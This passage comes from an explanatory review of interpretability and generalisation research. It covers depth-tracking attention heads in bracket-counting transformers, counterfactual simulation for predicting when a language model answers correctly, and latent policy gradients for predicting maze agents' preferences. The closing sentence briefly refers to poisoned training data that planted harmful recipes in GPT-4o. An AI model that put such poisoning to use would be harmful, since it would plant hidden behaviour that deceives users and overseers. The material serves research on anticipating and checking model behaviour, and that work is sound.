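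Transformers contain *attention heads*, which give each earlier symbol a weight that determines how much it affects the next stage of processing. The researchers recorded these weights at the end of each string, where the model gives its answer. They compared them with the *depth* at each bracket, which is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. In "())(()", the depths are 1, 0, −1, 0, 1 and 0. A negative depth breaks the nesting rule even when the totals match. Some familiar strings had negative depths, but the totals in those strings never matched, so they were false under both rules.

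A head *tracks depth* in a string if it gives all the brackets at negative depth more weight than any of the rest, or gives them all less. Li and colleagues looked for heads that did this in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of bracket.

Models with a depth-tracking head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on new strings. One-layer models, which never learned nesting, had no such heads. Knowing whether a model had one helped predict how it would treat new strings, even for an observer who already knew its number of layers and weight decay. Wherever models with the same settings varied widely in their scores, at least half of those without a depth-tracking head scored no higher than the bottom quarter of those with one.

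To check whether the models relied on these patterns, the researchers made every head give equal weight to all earlier symbols. Removing part of a system's activity in this way is called *ablation*. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.5 percentage points on average, but many models changed their answers to new strings considerably. The direction of the change depended on the type of head:

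- *Negative-depth detectors* always give more weight to brackets at negative depth. Models with these heads followed the nesting rule less after ablation.
- *Sign-matching heads* do so only when the whole string ends at a negative depth, and otherwise favour the other brackets. Models with these heads followed the nesting rule more after ablation.

Both types of head were about equally good evidence that a model would follow the nesting rule. A sign-matching head can therefore help an observer predict that a model will follow the rule, even though the head does not support the rule and may hinder it.

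The evidence for this surprising result is limited. Ablation flattened all the heads at once, so other heads may have contributed, although flattening them one at a time gave a weaker version of the same pattern. The researchers also sorted the heads by their behaviour on the new strings, which an observer would not have seen before the context changed. When they sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablation tended to weaken nesting for both types.

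Some heads also changed roles. Of those that tracked depth on familiar strings, 23% no longer did so reliably on new ones, and a quarter of the sign-matching heads became negative-depth detectors. So an observer could predict a model's answers correctly and still be wrong about what an individual head would do.

A depth-tracking head may predict the behaviour without causing it, as a barometer predicts rain. It is then useful only while it stays correlated with the behaviour, and a change of context can end that correlation, as it did for the critic's estimates in the CoinRun agent.

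### Causes of correct answers

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a language model, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, would still answer correctly when questions were presented differently. They found that the internal features the model uses are better predictors than those it doesn't. In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price was between two limits. It was right 96% of the time on familiar questions and 91% of the time when the currency format changed.

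Their most successful method, *counterfactual simulation*, works in three steps:

1. Write down a simple causal model of the task. For prices, the answer is yes if the price is above the lower limit and below the upper limit.
2. Find where the network stores an intermediate result, such as whether the price is above the lower limit. To do this, copy part of its activity from one question into another and check whether the answer changes as the causal model predicts.
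3. For a new question, copy the stored result into several familiar questions that the model answers correctly. If the answers change as expected, the network is probably still using its usual procedure, so the new answer is probably correct.

For example, suppose the price in a familiar question is below both limits, so the correct answer is no. If the stored result from a new question is "above the lower limit", copying it into the familiar question should change the answer to yes. If the answer doesn't change, the network may have answered the new question in some other way, perhaps by relying on the currency symbol.

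Huang and colleagues compared this method with the model's own confidence in its answers and with a *probe*, a simple classifier they trained to recognise correct answers from the network's activity at the end of the question. The table gives the chance that each method rates a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. The second task was to work out which person a sentence refers to.

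| Method | Prices, familiar | Prices, new currency format | Names, familiar | Names, another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

An observer who chose a method by its score on familiar price questions would have picked the probe, but after the currency format changed, the probe was no better than the model's confidence.

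Counterfactual simulation worked best on eight of the ten changes that Huang and colleagues tested. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on subjects from algebra to law, it had no clear advantage over confidence. These questions share little besides their format, so the causal model could capture very little of how to answer them.

A feature can also strongly affect the model's answer without being a good predictor of whether that answer is correct. Huang and colleagues found such features in the early layers of the network. They suggest that the model computes these features easily whether its final answer is right or wrong.

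### Are the two results comparable?

Li and colleagues found that a feature can predict a rule without supporting it, while Huang and colleagues found that causal features usually predict better. Both findings could be true, because the two groups were predicting different things.

| | Li and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they predicted | which rule a model would follow | whether an answer would be correct |
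| What they compared | 270 small models trained separately | answers from the same language model |
| Change of context | strings on which two rules disagree | changes that should not affect the task |
| Knowledge of the task | two candidate rules | a causal model of how to solve it |

The changes of context matter most for this comparison. A new currency format doesn't affect how limits and prices relate, so a wrong answer suggests that the usual procedure has failed. On Li and colleagues' new strings, a model that counts brackets may keep counting perfectly. Checking whether the model still uses its usual procedure would reveal no problem, even if the developers had wanted it to follow the nesting rule. To predict the disagreement, an observer would need to know in advance whether the model counted brackets or followed the nesting rule.

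A causal experiment on familiar strings might reveal which strategy a model uses, but it could also mislead. In the ablation, flattening the attention hardly affected answers on familiar strings, so an observer might have concluded that attention didn't matter. The effects of flattening on familiar and new strings were only weakly correlated, at 0.24. The models may have had other ways to answer familiar strings that didn't work on new ones.

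Huang and colleagues' evidence is a good reason to prefer causal features when the task stays the same and its solution is well understood. It does not show that causal features would do better at identifying which of two rules a model has learned. To find out, researchers would need to compare causal and non-causal features in the same models under the same change of context.

### Predicting preferences from training

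An agent's training history may also help predict its preferences, even if nobody has examined its internal workings or watched it in the new context. Brown and Young studied this with 298 maze agents, including the 108 described earlier. During training, the other 190 had also encountered a second object that had no effect on their reward. Brown and Young tested every agent on each of the 276 pairs of objects in 100 mazes.

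Preference scores fitted to each agent's choices predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of held-out pairs that were not close to a tie. But an observer can calculate such scores only after watching the agent choose between unfamiliar objects.

To predict preferences from training alone, Brown and Young developed a method they call *latent policy gradients*. It replaces a network of 4.8 million adjustable numbers with an imaginary learner that has only ten:

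1. Describe each object by its colour and shape. There are four colours and six shapes, which gives ten features.
2. Calculate how much the learner values each feature from its ten numbers and a fixed table. The table sets how quickly it comes to value each feature, and how much learning about one feature affects the others. The value of an object is the sum of the values of its colour and shape.
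3. Assume that the probability of going to an object is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. Reaching neither object counts as an option with a value of zero.
4. Simulate training by repeatedly adjusting the ten numbers to make the learner more likely to reach its target. An extra term stops it from becoming completely certain. If there is a second stage of training, continue from where the first one ended.
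5. Use the final values to predict choices between all the pairs.

The table in step 2 and two other settings together contain 57 numbers, which are the same for every agent. Brown and Young fitted these numbers by comparing the predictions with the choices of real agents.

Suppose training stops when the target's value reaches 1.5, and the learner picks up shape twice as fast as colour. If the target is a red cross, red gets a value of 0.5 and the cross shape gets 1.0. If the next target is a red ring, it already has a value of 0.5 because it is red, so training adds only 1.0, of which a third goes to red and two-thirds to the ring shape.

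| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of ring | Value of a red ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| Red ring only | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The last two learners are equally good at reaching red rings, but they differ in how often they choose a blue cross over a blue ring. Blue has no value for either of them. When a choice ends at one of the two objects, the learner trained in two stages picks the cross 58% of the time, while the one trained only on red rings picks it 27% of the time. An observer who knew only their latest target would expect both to have the same preference.

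The real agents showed similar effects. One trained on blue diamonds and then red crosses still liked blue things and diamonds. Another, trained on red diamonds and then red crosses, valued red more but crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals *blocking*. If an animal already expects food when it sees a light, it learns little about a sound later played with the light.

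### How well training predicts choices

Brown and Young compared their method with simpler ones. The scores below measure the mismatch between the predicted and actual probabilities of reaching the first object, the second, or neither, so lower is better. For the first column, they held back a quarter of the distinct training histories while fitting the method. For the second, they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training and then predicted the choices of agents with two.

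| Method | Training histories held back | From one stage to two |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Same, but ignoring the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Same, but using only the last target | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal chance of each outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The method's predictions for two stages are the most impressive result, because it had never been fitted to an agent that switched targets. Its score was about half that of equal guesses, and much better than that of a prediction based only on the last target. The order of the stages made little difference overall, though it could matter when both targets had the same colour or shape.

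In 87.71% of clear cases in its fitting data, the method correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. Excluding runs in which agents reached neither object lowered this to 79.03%, which is a better guide to how well the method predicts preferences between the two objects. Testing the method on its fitting data should not have raised this figure much, since the mismatch was almost as low for held-back histories (0.153) as for the full data (0.151).

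All the agents used the same network design and learning algorithm and operated in mazes. Each training history was run with only one random seed. The large number of related histories partly makes up for this, but the experiment cannot show how much two agents with the same history would differ. Such differences were very large between the copies of BERT on some questions.

The method also requires a suitable list of features to describe the objects. Colour and shape are obvious choices because the researchers built the objects from them. Nobody has a comparable list for everything a large language model might learn from its training data. The assumption that a target's value is the sum of its features' values would fail for an agent that liked red crosses but neither red things nor crosses in general.

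### What each kind of evidence requires

None of this evidence is free, and some of it relies on watching other agents in the new context first.

| Evidence | What the observer needs | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen tests | control over the agent's situation, and time to run the tests | the tests include the differences that matter, and the agent acts normally in them |
| Attention patterns | access to the network, and similar models tested in the new context to check the link | the same link holds for this model |
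| Counterfactual simulation | access to the network, a causal model of the task and familiar questions it answers correctly | the same solution still works after the change |
| Training history | full training records, and choices by related agents to fit the method | this agent learns in much the same way as the others |

Counterfactual simulation can also take a lot of computing. A language model makes one pass through its network for each small piece of an answer. An answer of 20 pieces takes 20 passes, so copying a stored result into ten familiar questions and generating an equally long answer to each takes 200. But the method doesn't need examples of wrong answers, which may be rare.

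An observer can save effort by using one kind of evidence to decide what other evidence to gather. For example, training records can suggest which tests to run. Someone who had read the poisonous recipes in Dubiński and colleagues' training data would have had good reason to ask GPT-4o about a fishing trip.
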